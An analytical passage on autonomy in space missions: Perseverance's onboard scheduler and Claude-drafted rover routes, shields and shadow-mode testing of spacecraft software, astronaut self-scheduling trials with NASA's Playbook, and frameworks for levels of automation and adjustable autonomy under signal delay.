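Later reports are also favourable. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, write that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity, paper finds* (2026) reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10%. How much that figure means depends on whether productivity refers to, for example, the number of observations, the amount of data or the sols needed for a campaign, and on which periods are compared. Perseverance's terrain, season and scientific goals have all changed since 2023, so a simple comparison of sols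 before and after the rollout would not isolate the planner's effect.

Nearly all these results come from people who built the planner or brought it into use. They are frank about its faults, but they also chose what to measure, and Chien calls the approach "overwhelmingly successful" both in his own talk and in the one he gave with Reich. A stronger test would run the same activities under the same conditions with both methods. Parjan and Gaines describe simulations that do this with plans from a period of fast driving between sols 385 and 410, to compare how far the rover would have travelled, but they do not report the distances. Running similar simulations for ordinary science sols, with outside researchers choosing the plans, would separate the planner's contribution from the effects of other changes on the mission.

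## Rover routes drafted by an AI model, and other learned planners

Perseverance's onboard planner, which Chien and colleagues describe as artificial intelligence, decides when the rover drives, while people on Earth choose the route. For two drives in December 2025, they started from a draft by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude is a learned planner, meaning that it gained its abilities by training on large amounts of data. MAPGEN and Perseverance's scheduler follow rules that engineers wrote, which makes their plans easier to check.

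### How people and the rover normally share a drive

Rover planners, also called drivers, lay out a route as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. They usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart to avoid hazards, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They can also mark keepout zones, which the rover must not enter.

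Between waypoints, the rover can steer itself with AutoNav, a program that maps the ground ahead from pairs of camera images. Maimone, Verma and colleagues describe the main driving modes in *Roving on the Edge*. In the standard autonomous mode, the rover steers around obstacles it detects and keepout zones set by people. In the unguarded mode, it exactly follows the path sent from Earth. By 11 December 2025, Perseverance had driven 42.3 km, about 75% of it in the standard autonomous mode and 23% in the unguarded mode. The researchers also report that over 90% of all driving was autonomous, presumably using a broader definition.

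Rovers still need waypoints when they drive with AutoNav. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, AutoNav images the ground only from the rover's position and cannot plan far ahead. It can avoid a boulder, but may be unable to detect that the gap beside the boulder leads to a field of sand.

### How Claude drafted the two routes

JPL's engineers first gathered data and experience from years of driving the rover and gave them to Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says the model needed this background to place waypoints effectively.

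Claude then analysed slope data from elevation maps and images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a Mars orbiter. JPL says Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints. It built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

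The engineers who reviewed the routes found that they needed only minor changes. In one example Anthropic gives, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers split the route more precisely there. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

The team also ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, which JPL calls a digital twin. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are predictions of the readings the rover would send home. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's software. Anthropic says the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. Neither organisation says whether the team repeated the simulation after the drivers' changes.

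Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive averaged about 98 metres an hour over two and a half hours, close to the rover's average of 93 in its standard autonomous mode. JPL's animation of that drive shows the rover evaluating several possible paths, and its orbital image shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines. Claude's waypoints therefore set the general course, while the rover's own software determined the path between them.

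### What "without the input of human route planners" means

JPL writes that the team used AI to create a safe route "without the input of human route planners". Taken literally, this contradicts Anthropic's account, in which drivers changed the route. The two are compatible if JPL means only the first draft. Even for that draft, people had selected the background material that Claude worked from. They also reviewed the result and decided to send it to Mars.

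The accounts also differ on what Claude saw. JPL says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures. Anthropic's account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and the company had no commercial reason to mention this limitation. If so, Claude had less information than a human planner would have had. That makes the small number of corrections more impressive, but the drives were not a like-for-like comparison between the model and a person.

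Some press reports credited Claude with more than either organisation did. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) says that the model "planned and executed entirely" the route, although the same article mentions manual tweaks and AutoNav. Claude finished its work before the commands left Earth and did not execute anything on Mars.

### What two drives can show

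The drives show that a general-purpose AI model can draft a route that experienced drivers will accept after small changes. The distances were not exceptional for Perseverance. Maimone and colleagues report that the rover drove 411.7 metres in a single sol in June 2025, 403 of them autonomously, and that by August it had driven more than 219 metres on 37 sols.

Two successful drives give very little evidence of how often such routes would fail. If one route in five failed, two in a row would still succeed 64% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one drive in a hundred fails, the team would need about 300 drives without a failure, assuming that the drives are independent and equally difficult. Even then, the result would measure the reliability of the whole process, including the reviewers, the simulation and AutoNav. To judge Claude's own reliability, the team would have to record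 every error in its drafts, including those people corrected.

According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that this use of Claude will halve route-planning time and make drives more consistent. The company does not explain how they arrived at this estimate or whether it includes review time. A fair test would have the model and several drivers plan routes over the same ground, then have reviewers assess the routes without knowing who drafted them.

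Staff losses give the team a clear reason to save time. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the robotic operations team, which Maimone and colleagues say reduced its size by 53.2%. Because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40% of them. These losses could also make AI drafts riskier, since the people who know the terrain well enough to plan a route are best able to find mistakes in one.

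There appears to be no public report of an AI-drafted drive after the first two, and no public technical paper on those two. *Roving on the Edge* covers the period of those drives but does not mention Claude. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) still described AI route preparation as something NASA was testing.

### Checking a plan that comes with no guarantee

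If a constraint-based planner such as MAPGEN works correctly, any schedule it produces satisfies every timing constraint in its network. Reviewers still have to check that those constraints are right and complete, but they do not have to recheck the schedule against each one.

Claude's routes are not guaranteed to obey the limits engineers set. If engineers tell it to avoid slopes steeper than 20 degrees, it is less likely to draft a steeper route but still might. Asking the model to criticise its own draft may remove some errors, but it can miss a sand ripple that it missed the first time because it is relying on the same images and training.

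Engineers can recover part of the guarantee by testing the finished route. For example, a program could measure the slope under every segment on the height map and reject the route if any segment is too steep. A route that passes is within the slope limit on that map, whoever drafted it. Routes drawn by people need such tests too, because drivers also make mistakes, so the mission did not lose a proof of safety by using Claude. However, Claude's mistakes are less familiar to drivers, who have learned what to look for mainly from mistakes made by people.

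Safety depends on the simulator and the reviewer for anything the tests do not cover, and both can misjudge the ground. Maimone and colleagues describe a hill called Summerland Trail, which Perseverance began to climb in autumn 2024. The slope was initially 15 to 20 degrees, and the team expected an easy climb because the surface looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The surface was much looser than expected, and the wheels slipped so badly that many drives stopped early. Drivers eventually found a better route on the northern side, where rocks showed through the soil.

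People planned that route, but a model working from orbital images could make the same mistake. The rover's onboard slip limits caught it, whereas a slope test or a simulation that assumed firm ground would have missed it. Onboard checks are valuable because they use measurements of the actual terrain, though they only work once the rover has reached it.

A reviewer has the best chance of catching what the software misses, but only if they keep checking carefully after a long run of good drafts.

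### Learning only part of the job

Engineers have to take less on trust when a learned model only judges the terrain and conventional software chooses the path. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes such a system. Its developers took pictures from Perseverance's navigation cameras and marked where the rover's wheels later went. They then trained a model to relate the ground's appearance to the rover's mechanical response, including the movement of its suspension, without having to label the pictures by hand.

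The model scores each patch of ground in a new image for how easy it would be to cross. A path planner combines these scores with a map of penalties based on the shape of the terrain, then searches for a route. Engineers can inspect the search and the combined map, but they cannot guarantee that a score is right. If a good score can cancel out a high penalty in the combined map, the model could make a dangerous slope look acceptable, so some limits should probably be absolute.

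The training data contains only ground that Perseverance crossed, and it has few examples of the most dangerous places because drivers and AutoNav avoid them. The developers tested the system with a rover on Earth, mostly on flat ground with large rocks as obstacles. The test showed that the model could work in surroundings that looked unlike its training pictures. It did not show whether the model could recognise a slippery hill, where it would add the most information to a map of the terrain's shape.

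### Software that checks each command

A spacecraft that acts on a learned model's decisions without waiting for Earth needs an automatic reviewer. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) writes that rule-based autonomy can be certified but is brittle, while learned autonomy is more capable but hard to verify. In his proposed system, a small AI model translates plain-language instructions into PDDL+, a formal language for planning problems, so that other software can check the result against constraints. A separate, verified program called a shield protects the spacecraft during operation.

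A shield lets engineers verify a small program instead of a large model. Its guarantee covers only the dangers they have specified, and it needs a safe alternative when it rejects a command. A rover can usually just stop, but a spacecraft in the middle of a landing needs another option.

Shield AI (2026), a company that develops autonomous piloting software, reports a test in orbit in which a satellite carried out 189 commands from the company's Hivemind software over 24 hours. SAFE, an autonomy framework from Sedaro, had approved each command. The satellite led a constellation of six, but the other five were virtual. The number of approved commands is weak evidence of how well SAFE would catch a dangerous one. A better measure would be how many dangerous commands it rejected and how many it let through, including commands that engineers had deliberately made unsafe.

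### Shadow mode and a mission without ground commands

Engineers can also test software in shadow mode, where it receives live data and makes decisions that the spacecraft does not carry out. They compare those decisions with what the people or software in control did. A bad decision does no harm, and the test includes real sensor noise and faults that a simulation might leave out.

A new planner usually runs in shadow mode while an established system keeps control. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) did the reverse in an orbital test, letting a neural network control a satellite while the safety software ran in shadow mode. One program looked for situations outside those that engineers had verified, and another checked whether the satellite was approaching safety limits. Engineers could see how each program would have responded, but neither could have stopped a bad command during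 the test.

AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans to use shadow mode as a step towards removing ground control altogether. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) quotes the company's announcement of its autonomy software, Solo, which will first run in shadow mode on a spacecraft called DeepSpace-2. In 2027, the company intends to launch Autonomy-1, which is meant to complete its whole mission after leaving the rocket "without a single command from the ground". People would still choose the mission's goals, but only before launch.

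DeepSpace-2, the shadow-mode flight, does not appear to have launched as of October 2026. isstracker.pl's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft* reports that the company finished assembling the spacecraft in June and still had to test it. DeepSpace-2 is due to share a rocket with a lunar lander late in 2026, then fly past a near-Earth asteroid that will depend on the launch date. If the lander is delayed, AstroForge will have less time to learn from Solo's decisions before Autonomy-1 flies.

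Even a successful shadow flight would not show how Solo performs when its own decisions are carried out. Suppose ground controllers order a 10-second engine burn when Solo would have chosen 12 seconds. All later readings reflect the 10-second burn, so Solo makes its next decision from a position that its own choice would not have produced. If Solo's errors tend to compound, shadow mode could hide that. Engineers can simulate the path Solo would have taken, but that means relying on a simulator again.

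In shadow mode, someone must also decide which was right when the software and the controllers disagree. A difference of two seconds might be an error or an improvement. Agreement is not conclusive either, because most of a flight is uneventful and almost any sensible program would do nothing during those periods. The most important situations, such as a sensor failure during the flyby, may never occur on the test flight.

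Both of AstroForge's earlier missions failed, which is a reason for caution. Ground control did not save those missions, and a spacecraft able to diagnose its own faults might plausibly survive a loss of contact, but Solo has yet to demonstrate this in space.

Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, argues that AI is not yet intelligent enough to navigate the unknown and keep human travellers safe. The objection is strongest for crewed flight. AstroForge would risk only its own uncrewed spacecraft, so it can reasonably accept a higher chance of failure than a crewed mission could. The doubt about unfamiliar situations still applies, because a small asteroid that no spacecraft has visited may differ from anything in Solo's tests, and a flyby gives the software only one attempt.

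## Astronauts who schedule their own work

AstroForge wants its spacecraft to need no commands from Earth after launch. On a crewed mission, the astronauts could do some of the planning now done on the ground. Astronauts on the International Space Station normally follow a schedule written by people on Earth. Over the past decade, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center have given crews a planning tool called Playbook and let them arrange part of their own working day, which the researchers call self-scheduling.

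### How the ground plans a day on the station

Planning for a crew's stay starts more than a year before launch, and specialists on the ground later spend several weeks scheduling the individual activities. The resulting timeline sets out each astronaut's day to within five minutes, according to *Lessons Learned from International Space Station Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test* by Marquez, Hillenius and colleagues.

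The timeline has to satisfy many kinds of constraint. One activity may have to follow another within a set period, or need a radio link to the ground. Two astronauts may need the same cramped workspace. International agreements fix how many hours go to science, and a late cargo ship can disrupt the whole crew's schedule. The planners' software, Score, does not model all of these constraints, so people have to check the rest.

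The planners aim to have a stable timeline six days before the crew carries it out. After that, any change needs a formal request, which representatives of every control centre must approve. This gives experts in different time zones a chance to check the plan and arrange to be on duty. Planners make no changes on the day, but the crew can do lower-priority jobs from a Task List at any time.

Controllers could still write a schedule this way for a crew near Mars and send it days ahead. When something goes wrong on the station, they usually repair the schedule in conversation with the crew, but the signal delay would prevent this near Mars. The astronauts would also know more than controllers about how the day's work was going. Another reason for self-scheduling, besides distance, is that astronauts have been asking for more autonomy since early in NASA's space programmes, as Marquez, Hillenius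 and colleagues note in *Increasing Crew Autonomy for Long Duration Exploration Missions*.

### What a crew member sees in Playbook

Playbook resembles a shared calendar, with a horizontal timeline for each crew member. Users can drag an activity to another time, give it to a colleague or add one from a list. A planner on the ground first enters the activities and their constraints and decides which activities are flexible. The crew cannot move the others, which may need close coordination with controllers or have to happen at a certain time for scientific reasons.

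When a user moves an activity, Playbook checks it against the constraints in its model, which may require a particular astronaut, a certain order of activities or sole use of a piece of equipment. Playbook lets the user put the activity in a forbidden place and marks the violation in red, whereas MAPGEN stopped an activity at the edge of its permitted range. A user can therefore break a rule temporarily while rearranging a crowded day, as some of MAPGEN's users had wanted to do.

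*Facilitating Crew-Computer Collaboration During Mixed-Initiative Space Mission Planning* (Zheng, Shelat and Marquez, 2023) describes several aids for people who are not expert planners. Playbook explains each constraint violation in simple language. Grey "no-go zones" cover the times at which the selected activity would break a constraint. The software also suggests a fix where it can, and applies it only if the user accepts. A fix may move several activities. A "network move" shifts a group of linked activities together so that they keep their required order and spacing.

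None of these aids produces a complete schedule. Zheng and colleagues worry that an automatically generated schedule would obscure the crew's preferences, and that astronauts would follow it without knowing why its activities were in that order. They also object that it would not account for changes during the day. That is less convincing, because Perseverance's onboard planner reschedules using current readings. The objection holds only for changes that nobody has entered and no sensor has detected.

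### One astronaut's five sessions on the station

Between December 2016 and July 2017, one astronaut used Playbook in five sessions aboard the station. She had trained for an hour on the ground several months earlier. The first session was practice on an invented day. In the second, she followed a schedule from the ground but could change the flexible parts, and in the third she filled an afternoon with activities from the Task List. In the fourth and fifth, she planned her entire day, choosing from more activities than would fit. The team avoided holding sessions on days with spacewalks, arriving spacecraft or irregular sleep.

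In the fourth session, she could not produce a schedule without violations. The no-go zones for one activity covered the whole timeline, so every time appeared wrong. Marquez and colleagues explain that this happens when the solution requires moving several activities.

The earlier example of heating, a panorama and a measurement shows why. Suppose the heating starts at minute 0 and the measurement at minute 90. The panorama has to start at least 25 minutes after the heating starts and at least 70 minutes before the measurement starts. It therefore cannot start before minute 25 or after minute 20, so the no-go zone covers the whole timeline. Moving the measurement to minute 95 would let the panorama start at minute 25, but the grey shading doesn't indicate this to the user.

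According to Zheng and colleagues, the astronaut said she had struggled partly because she did not understand the reasons for the constraints. MAPGEN's operators had a similar problem when the software blocked a change. In the fifth session, the astronaut produced a schedule without violations. This may have been because of practice or an easier set of activities, since the two days differed and she was the only participant.

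The astronaut planned each day two days ahead, the shortest time in which the ground could process and approve her changes. If she and the ground made conflicting changes, Playbook kept hers, but mission control could override them.

Self-scheduling made more work for ground teams. Before each session, planners had to choose a suitable day, set priorities and enter the constraints. Afterwards they had to copy the astronaut's schedule into the station's usual software. They also had to contact everyone who might need to support an activity, because nobody knew the exact times until the day before. This was particularly hard for the team that supports the crew's equipment, because its members specialise in different hardware and the position is on call rather than staffed for nearly 12 hours a day.

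Marquez and colleagues conclude that self-scheduling is feasible in spaceflight. Their sessions support that conclusion for carefully chosen days, but they were a demonstration rather than an experiment and did not compare self-scheduled days with days planned on the ground. The sessions also suggest that self-scheduling would require more than better software for astronauts, because the people supporting them would have to accept a less predictable timetable.

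### Novices under the sea and in the laboratory

More than 60 people have tried self-scheduling in simulated missions, some of them in an undersea habitat for NASA's NEEMO programme. Zheng and colleagues report that NEEMO crews with little training planned simulated spacewalks under many constraints without violating any. Some crew members wanted to reschedule every day and others not at all, and a few wanted to add their own activities to protect their time. Playbook's developers made these observations and did not compare the crews with people using another tool.

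In 2016, crews also tried short scheduling exercises in HERA, an isolated habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Gale, Yashar and colleagues used the data to study how crew members schedule activities alone and as a team (*Evaluation of Self Scheduling Exercises Completed by Analog Crewmembers*, 2021).

A laboratory experiment gives clearer evidence of what makes scheduling difficult. In *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines*, Marquez, Edwards and colleagues (2021) had 15 novices each solve the same set of problems, which varied in the number and type of constraints. This let the researchers compare each person's performance across problems. Both the number and the type of constraints affected how efficiently and effectively participants scheduled and how hard they found the work. Participants performed worse with many constraints but seemed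 to manage a small number.

The researchers also found that the effect of added constraints on participants' situational awareness depended on the type of constraint. In *The Path to Crew Autonomy*, Shyr, Edwards and colleagues found no significant difference in novices' awareness between building a schedule and changing an existing one, though this does not mean that the novices understood either schedule well. Zheng and colleagues concluded from the laboratory work that software should identify and explain constraints, because users could not plan successfully from simplified visual cues alone.

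### Scheduling with a signal delay

From October 2021, HERA crews used Playbook to schedule their real working days for most of a mission. *Promoting Crew Autonomy in a Human Spaceflight Earth Analog Mission through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, Shelat and Karasinski, 2022) describes the plan for the habitat's sixth campaign, a series of four missions. In each mission, four people with backgrounds similar to astronauts' spent 45 days on a simulated journey to Phobos, a moon of Mars. Messages between the crew and mission control took 30 seconds to five minutes each way. The crew gained more control over its schedule as the mission went on.

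| Phase | Length | What the crew could move | What the ground planner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 7 days | Nothing | Set the whole timeline |
| Limited autonomy | 8 days | Flexible activities | Approved every change |
| High autonomy | 30 days | Flexible activities | Stepped in only if a change caused a violation |

The main experiment took place in the limited phase. Each crew member planned one day for all four people, after the crew had met to discuss its preferences. The planner had 75 minutes to schedule every activity on a list. The crew carried out the plan at least two days later.

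After planning, each person rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which runs from 0 to 100. The eight people on the first two missions averaged 39.1, compared with 49.2 for 15 people in an earlier laboratory experiment. Marquez and colleagues consider the scores roughly equal, but say they would need complete data and a more direct comparison to confirm this. Every HERA crew worked with a signal delay, so the comparison does not isolate the delay's effect.

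### Whether the aids helped

The first two crews planned without no-go zones or suggested fixes, and the other two planned with both. *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez, 2025) reports that people with the aids finished 20% faster and committed 33% fewer violations, but neither difference was statistically significant.

A larger study would help, but the number of crews matters as much as the number of people. Each four-person crew either had the aids or did not, and its members could influence one another, so the comparison is closer to two crews against two than to eight people against eight. The days the crews planned also varied widely in the number of activities and constraints.

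Each crew in the seventh campaign had to schedule eight days, up from four, and this time the first two crews had the aids. *Multidimensional Usability Assessment in Spaceflight Analog Missions* (Shelat, Homer and colleagues, 2025) combined questionnaires from all 32 people in the two campaigns. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, Playbook averaged 88.4 among those with the aids and 81.6 among those without. NASA's handbook on designing for human users suggests that usable systems generally score about 85.

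That difference was not statistically significant. Of six more specific ratings, only efficiency (p = 0.033) and dependability, meaning whether users felt in control (p = 0.018), improved significantly. But Shelat and colleagues ran seven tests, and neither result would be significant if they had allowed for that by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by seven. The rating for how easily people learned to use the tool improved least.

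These ratings measure what people thought of Playbook, not how well a crew understood its schedule, such as whether the crew could predict what would happen if an experiment overran. The two aids might affect that understanding differently. A no-go zone shows the user where a problem lies, while a suggested fix can remove the problem without the user learning why it arose. Because crews had both aids or neither, the comparison cannot separate the aids' effects.

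### How crews used the freedom

HERA crews changed their schedules even when nobody required them to plan. *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025) reports preliminary results from the sixth campaign, in which crews rescheduled about one in four flexible activities. About half of the start-time changes were 30 minutes or less, and a sixth were five minutes or less. Crews often moved a later activity to the current time or postponed one that was due to start. The astronaut on the station had also updated her timeline, unprompted, to show when she actually started each activity.

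Crews mostly seem to have adjusted the day's schedule rather than redesigned it. They started from a complete timeline written by a ground planner, and it is unclear whether they would have treated a draft written by software the same way. MAPGEN's operators rarely used the command that built a complete plan, but they had to defend the plan to colleagues, which an astronaut rearranging her own afternoon may not need to do.

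People rescheduled more often on some missions and in some crew roles than in others, but Marquez found no significant correlation between how often they rescheduled and their age, personality or liking for autonomy. In the sixth campaign, the first crew rated the benefits of self-scheduling more highly than the second crew did, but rescheduled less often.

### Crews that run the equipment themselves

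A distant crew would also have to take over some of the work that controllers do on the spacecraft's equipment. *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, by Frank, Iverson and colleagues, describes an experiment in which NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations project had crews manage two of the station's systems with the help of software tools. The systems were the Total Organic Carbon Analyzer, which checks the station's water quality, and a set of laptops.

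Frank and colleagues chose these systems because they were representative of what a future crew might have to run alone. But the laptops were not critical, so a mistake with one was unlikely to endanger anybody. Managing laptops is therefore weak evidence that a crew could take over life support, where a fault may leave little time to diagnose it.

The project later automated more of the work. In another test on the station, a crew member could start up an equipment rack with a single action, and software then carried out the steps for power, cooling and data without help from controllers. This could be valuable in a medical emergency, when the crew might have nobody to spare for a long procedure.

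Small crews cannot do everything that a control centre does. NASA planned for Gateway, a station near the Moon, to have four astronauts aboard for only a few months a year. When nobody was aboard, the station had to be able to operate for up to 21 days without contact with the ground, so software would have to do any rescheduling during that time.

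## Deciding who controls what, and when control changes hands

Under NASA's plan for Gateway, software would reschedule the station's work while nobody was aboard, and an arriving crew could then take over some of those decisions. This requires rules for who makes each decision, when that changes, and what the new decision-maker has to know. Researchers have worked on such rules since the 1970s, first for undersea machines.

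### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles that people control from a distance. Their report included a scale of ten levels of automation, which became very influential. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used a revised version. In outline, its levels are:

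1. The computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto an action, then carries it out.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
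10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Signal delay can change the level at which a system operates in practice. Suppose a rover near level 6 announces an action and allows 10 minutes for a veto, but signals take 12 minutes to reach Earth. The rover will act before anyone on Earth receives the announcement, so it is effectively operating at level 7.

Parasuraman and colleagues set a level of automation separately for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They do this because a single level cannot describe a system that automates only part of a job. For example, a spacecraft might measure the pressure in a fuel tank and work out that a valve has stuck, but leave the choice of repair to people. It would be highly automated in gathering and analysing information but not in deciding. To choose the levels, designers first consider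 the effects on people, such as their workload and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

The table applies this model to MAPGEN and to Perseverance's onboard planner. The levels are approximate.

| Function | MAPGEN, on the ground | Perseverance's onboard planner |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Low: people interpreted the rover's data and chose the requests | High: software reads temperatures, battery charge and the progress of activities |
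| Analysing it | High: software calculated permitted times and simulated power use | High: software predicts heating needs and battery charge |
| Deciding | About level 4: software proposed times, and people could change them | About level 7: software sets times and drops activities, and the team finds out later |
| Acting | Level 1: people prepared and sent the commands | About level 7: software starts command sequences that people wrote |

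The two planners differ most in deciding and acting, though Perseverance's planner is at level 7 only for decisions about timing and about which activities to leave out. MAPGEN also stopped operators from moving an activity past a limit. The scale doesn't cover such restrictions on the person's choices, because it describes only how much say the person has over the computer's.

### What a fixed scale leaves out

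Critics object that the scale treats control as a fixed quantity, so the person must lose whatever control the machine gains. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that designers should start from interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other to do its work. For example, Perseverance's planner depends on operators to set time limits wide enough for a cold motor to warm up, a dependence that the table above does not show.

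Defenders of the scale can reply that Parasuraman and colleagues themselves write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Sheridan also remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. On this view, the scale is a rough way to compare designs, and setting a level for each function already makes it less crude.

The reply is fair as a defence of the authors, but the scale still doesn't show what each party must tell the other. Two systems can have the same level for every function and still require very different things of their operators. Designers can use the scale to record who decides, but they also need to list what information each party must give the other.

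### Changing the level during a mission

*Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) is about systems whose level of autonomy changes while they run. The goal was for a crew to do as much as possible with its machines while stepping in as rarely as possible.

Their main reason was that the crew would have little time. One proposed timetable for a 600-day stay on Mars gave each person an hour a day to monitor, maintain and repair equipment. In a 90-day test on Earth, a crew of four spent about 1.5 hours a day on maintenance and repair alone, even though they had far fewer systems than a Mars base would and engineers outside helped them around the clock. Most of a base's equipment would therefore have to run by itself, but the crew would still need to interrupt it for repairs.

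Dorais and colleagues use "level of autonomy" in four senses. The first is the complexity of the commands a system accepts, since "find evidence of layers in a rock" leaves a rover far more to work out than "go straight for 10 metres". The other three are how many subsystems run automatically, how long they can do so, and when the system may override a person. A rover could be highly autonomous in one sense and not in another, for instance if it drove itself for a year but obeyed every command, however dangerous.

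A person, another system or the autonomous system itself can change the level. The examples below, from the same paper, show how the function and the trigger vary.

| Who changes the level | Function | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Crew member | A rover's camera, while the rover continues its mission | Something worth a closer look |
| Engineer | The flow of oxygen or carbon dioxide | A wish to try a new method |
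| Control software | Any control that relies on a particular sensor | Someone removes the sensor to calibrate or repair it |
| Low-level controller | Its own task, which it refers to a supervising program | Conditions outside the range it can handle |

NASA tested several of these ideas in 1997, when four people lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days. Plants in another chamber turned the crew's carbon dioxide into oxygen, and software managed the gases around the clock for 73 days. The software's top layer planned how to store and use the gases, the middle layer chose the sequence of actions, and the bottom layer operated the hardware. People could take over one layer without switching off the others.

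Managing the gases took engineers 6 to 8 hours a week, plus 6 hours for each waste burn and 3 hours for each harvest, or roughly 18 to 20 hours a week. In earlier tests, engineers spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support controls. That earlier figure appears to cover all the life-support systems, not just the gases, so the comparison exaggerates the saving.

When an engineer took manual control, the software did not overwrite the engineer's commands. Dorais and colleagues propose a different rule for rovers, whose software should stop a crew member from accidentally draining the batteries or tipping the rover over. Both rules are sensible, but they conflict over whose command prevails, so designers have to decide this for each function before a disagreement arises.

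Ground controllers could work with Remote Agent, NASA's control software for the Deep Space One probe, in four ways. They could send traditional command sequences, send conditional sequences that let the software recover from faults, let the software follow a plan while they sent occasional commands, or leave it to make and carry out its own plans. Some of the same researchers later took a more gradual approach. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2008) describes technology for automating procedures in increments, to free people for other work without unnecessary risk.

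### Delegating a named procedure

Setting the automation level for every function by hand could become a job in itself. In the workshop proceedings edited by Ferguson and colleagues, Christopher Miller suggests borrowing from sports teams. A coach names a play, and the players know what it involves and work out the details. Miller's playbook is a way of instructing uncrewed military vehicles, and is separate from the Playbook scheduling tool that astronauts use.

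Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate. A supervisor can give a goal, a full or partial plan, things to avoid, things the plan must include, or a policy for judging which outcomes are better. One instruction can combine several of these. The subordinate must comply with the first four if it can and report if it cannot.

In Miller's prototype, an operator might choose a mission to put an enemy airfield out of use. The operator must then specify a target, a home base, and places for the aircraft to assemble and meet. A planning program fills in the rest based on the usual phases of such a mission, so five selections can be enough to produce a plan for several aircraft. An operator who wants more control can specify the route or choose the aircraft, and the program reports a problem if the result isn't feasible, for instance if the target is too far away for the available fuel.

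A rover version might have a procedure called "approach and photograph". An operator could name the rock, forbid slopes above 15 degrees and require the rover to finish with its battery at least 60% charged. The rover would choose the path and timing. Perseverance's team already sets similar limits for the onboard planner, but here the operator would delegate the whole job instead of scheduling its parts.

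The duty to report is harder to carry out on Mars because a rover may have to wait hours for an answer, whereas an aircraft's operator may be able to revise an impossible instruction within seconds. The rover's instructions therefore need to include what to do in the meantime, such as parking or moving on to another rock. The two prototypes Miller describes also provide only limited evidence, because neither was complete and his paper does not compare operators who used them with operators who gave detailed commands.

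### Whether Earth can respond in time

A simple timing test can rule out ground control for some decisions. People on Earth can prevent harm only if

wait for contact + two signal trips + decision time < time to harm

If a radio signal takes 12 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth and a team on Earth needs 15 minutes to decide, a reply reaches Mars at least 12 + 15 + 12 = 39 minutes after the original message was sent, even with no wait for contact.

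A seven-minute landing on Mars is over before people on Earth can respond, so control has to be on board. Deciding faster would not help, because the signals alone take 24 minutes. But a fault that will drain a battery in ten hours leaves time for people to act. The signals and the decision take 39 minutes together, so the spacecraft can wait up to 9 hours 21 minutes for contact.

That wait has to include any delay before the command can reach the spacecraft. Suppose a relay satellite first passes over the rover eight hours after the battery fault, stays in contact for 20 minutes and returns at hour 12. The command would arrive 39 minutes after the first pass begins, when the satellite has already left. The rover cannot receive it until the satellite returns, two hours after the battery runs out.

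Engineers can also change the result by increasing the time before harm occurs. Safe mode does this by making the battery last longer. But during a landing or an engine burn, there may be no safe way to pause.

Dorais and colleagues describe a simulation of a spacecraft entering orbit around Saturn, where radio signals take more than an hour to reach Earth. The main engine overheated as its burn began, so the software shut it down. If the spacecraft had waited for instructions from Earth, it could have flown past the planet. The software switched to a backup engine it had already prepared, made a new plan and resumed the burn once the spacecraft had cooled. It had also warmed up a spare gyroscope, which it needed when the first one failed. If a backup takes an hour to prepare and an emergency allows only ten minutes, the decision to prepare it has to be made before the fault occurs.

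The test for assigning control changes when a crew is present, because the crew can command the spacecraft with almost no signal delay. Fong (2021), in *Autonomous Systems and Robotics*, expects astronauts on Mars to handle routine operations and urgent problems while mission control concentrates on strategic planning. NASA requires crewed spacecraft to allow manual control, but a crew still needs time to notice and understand a problem.

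### Whether a better decision is worth the wait

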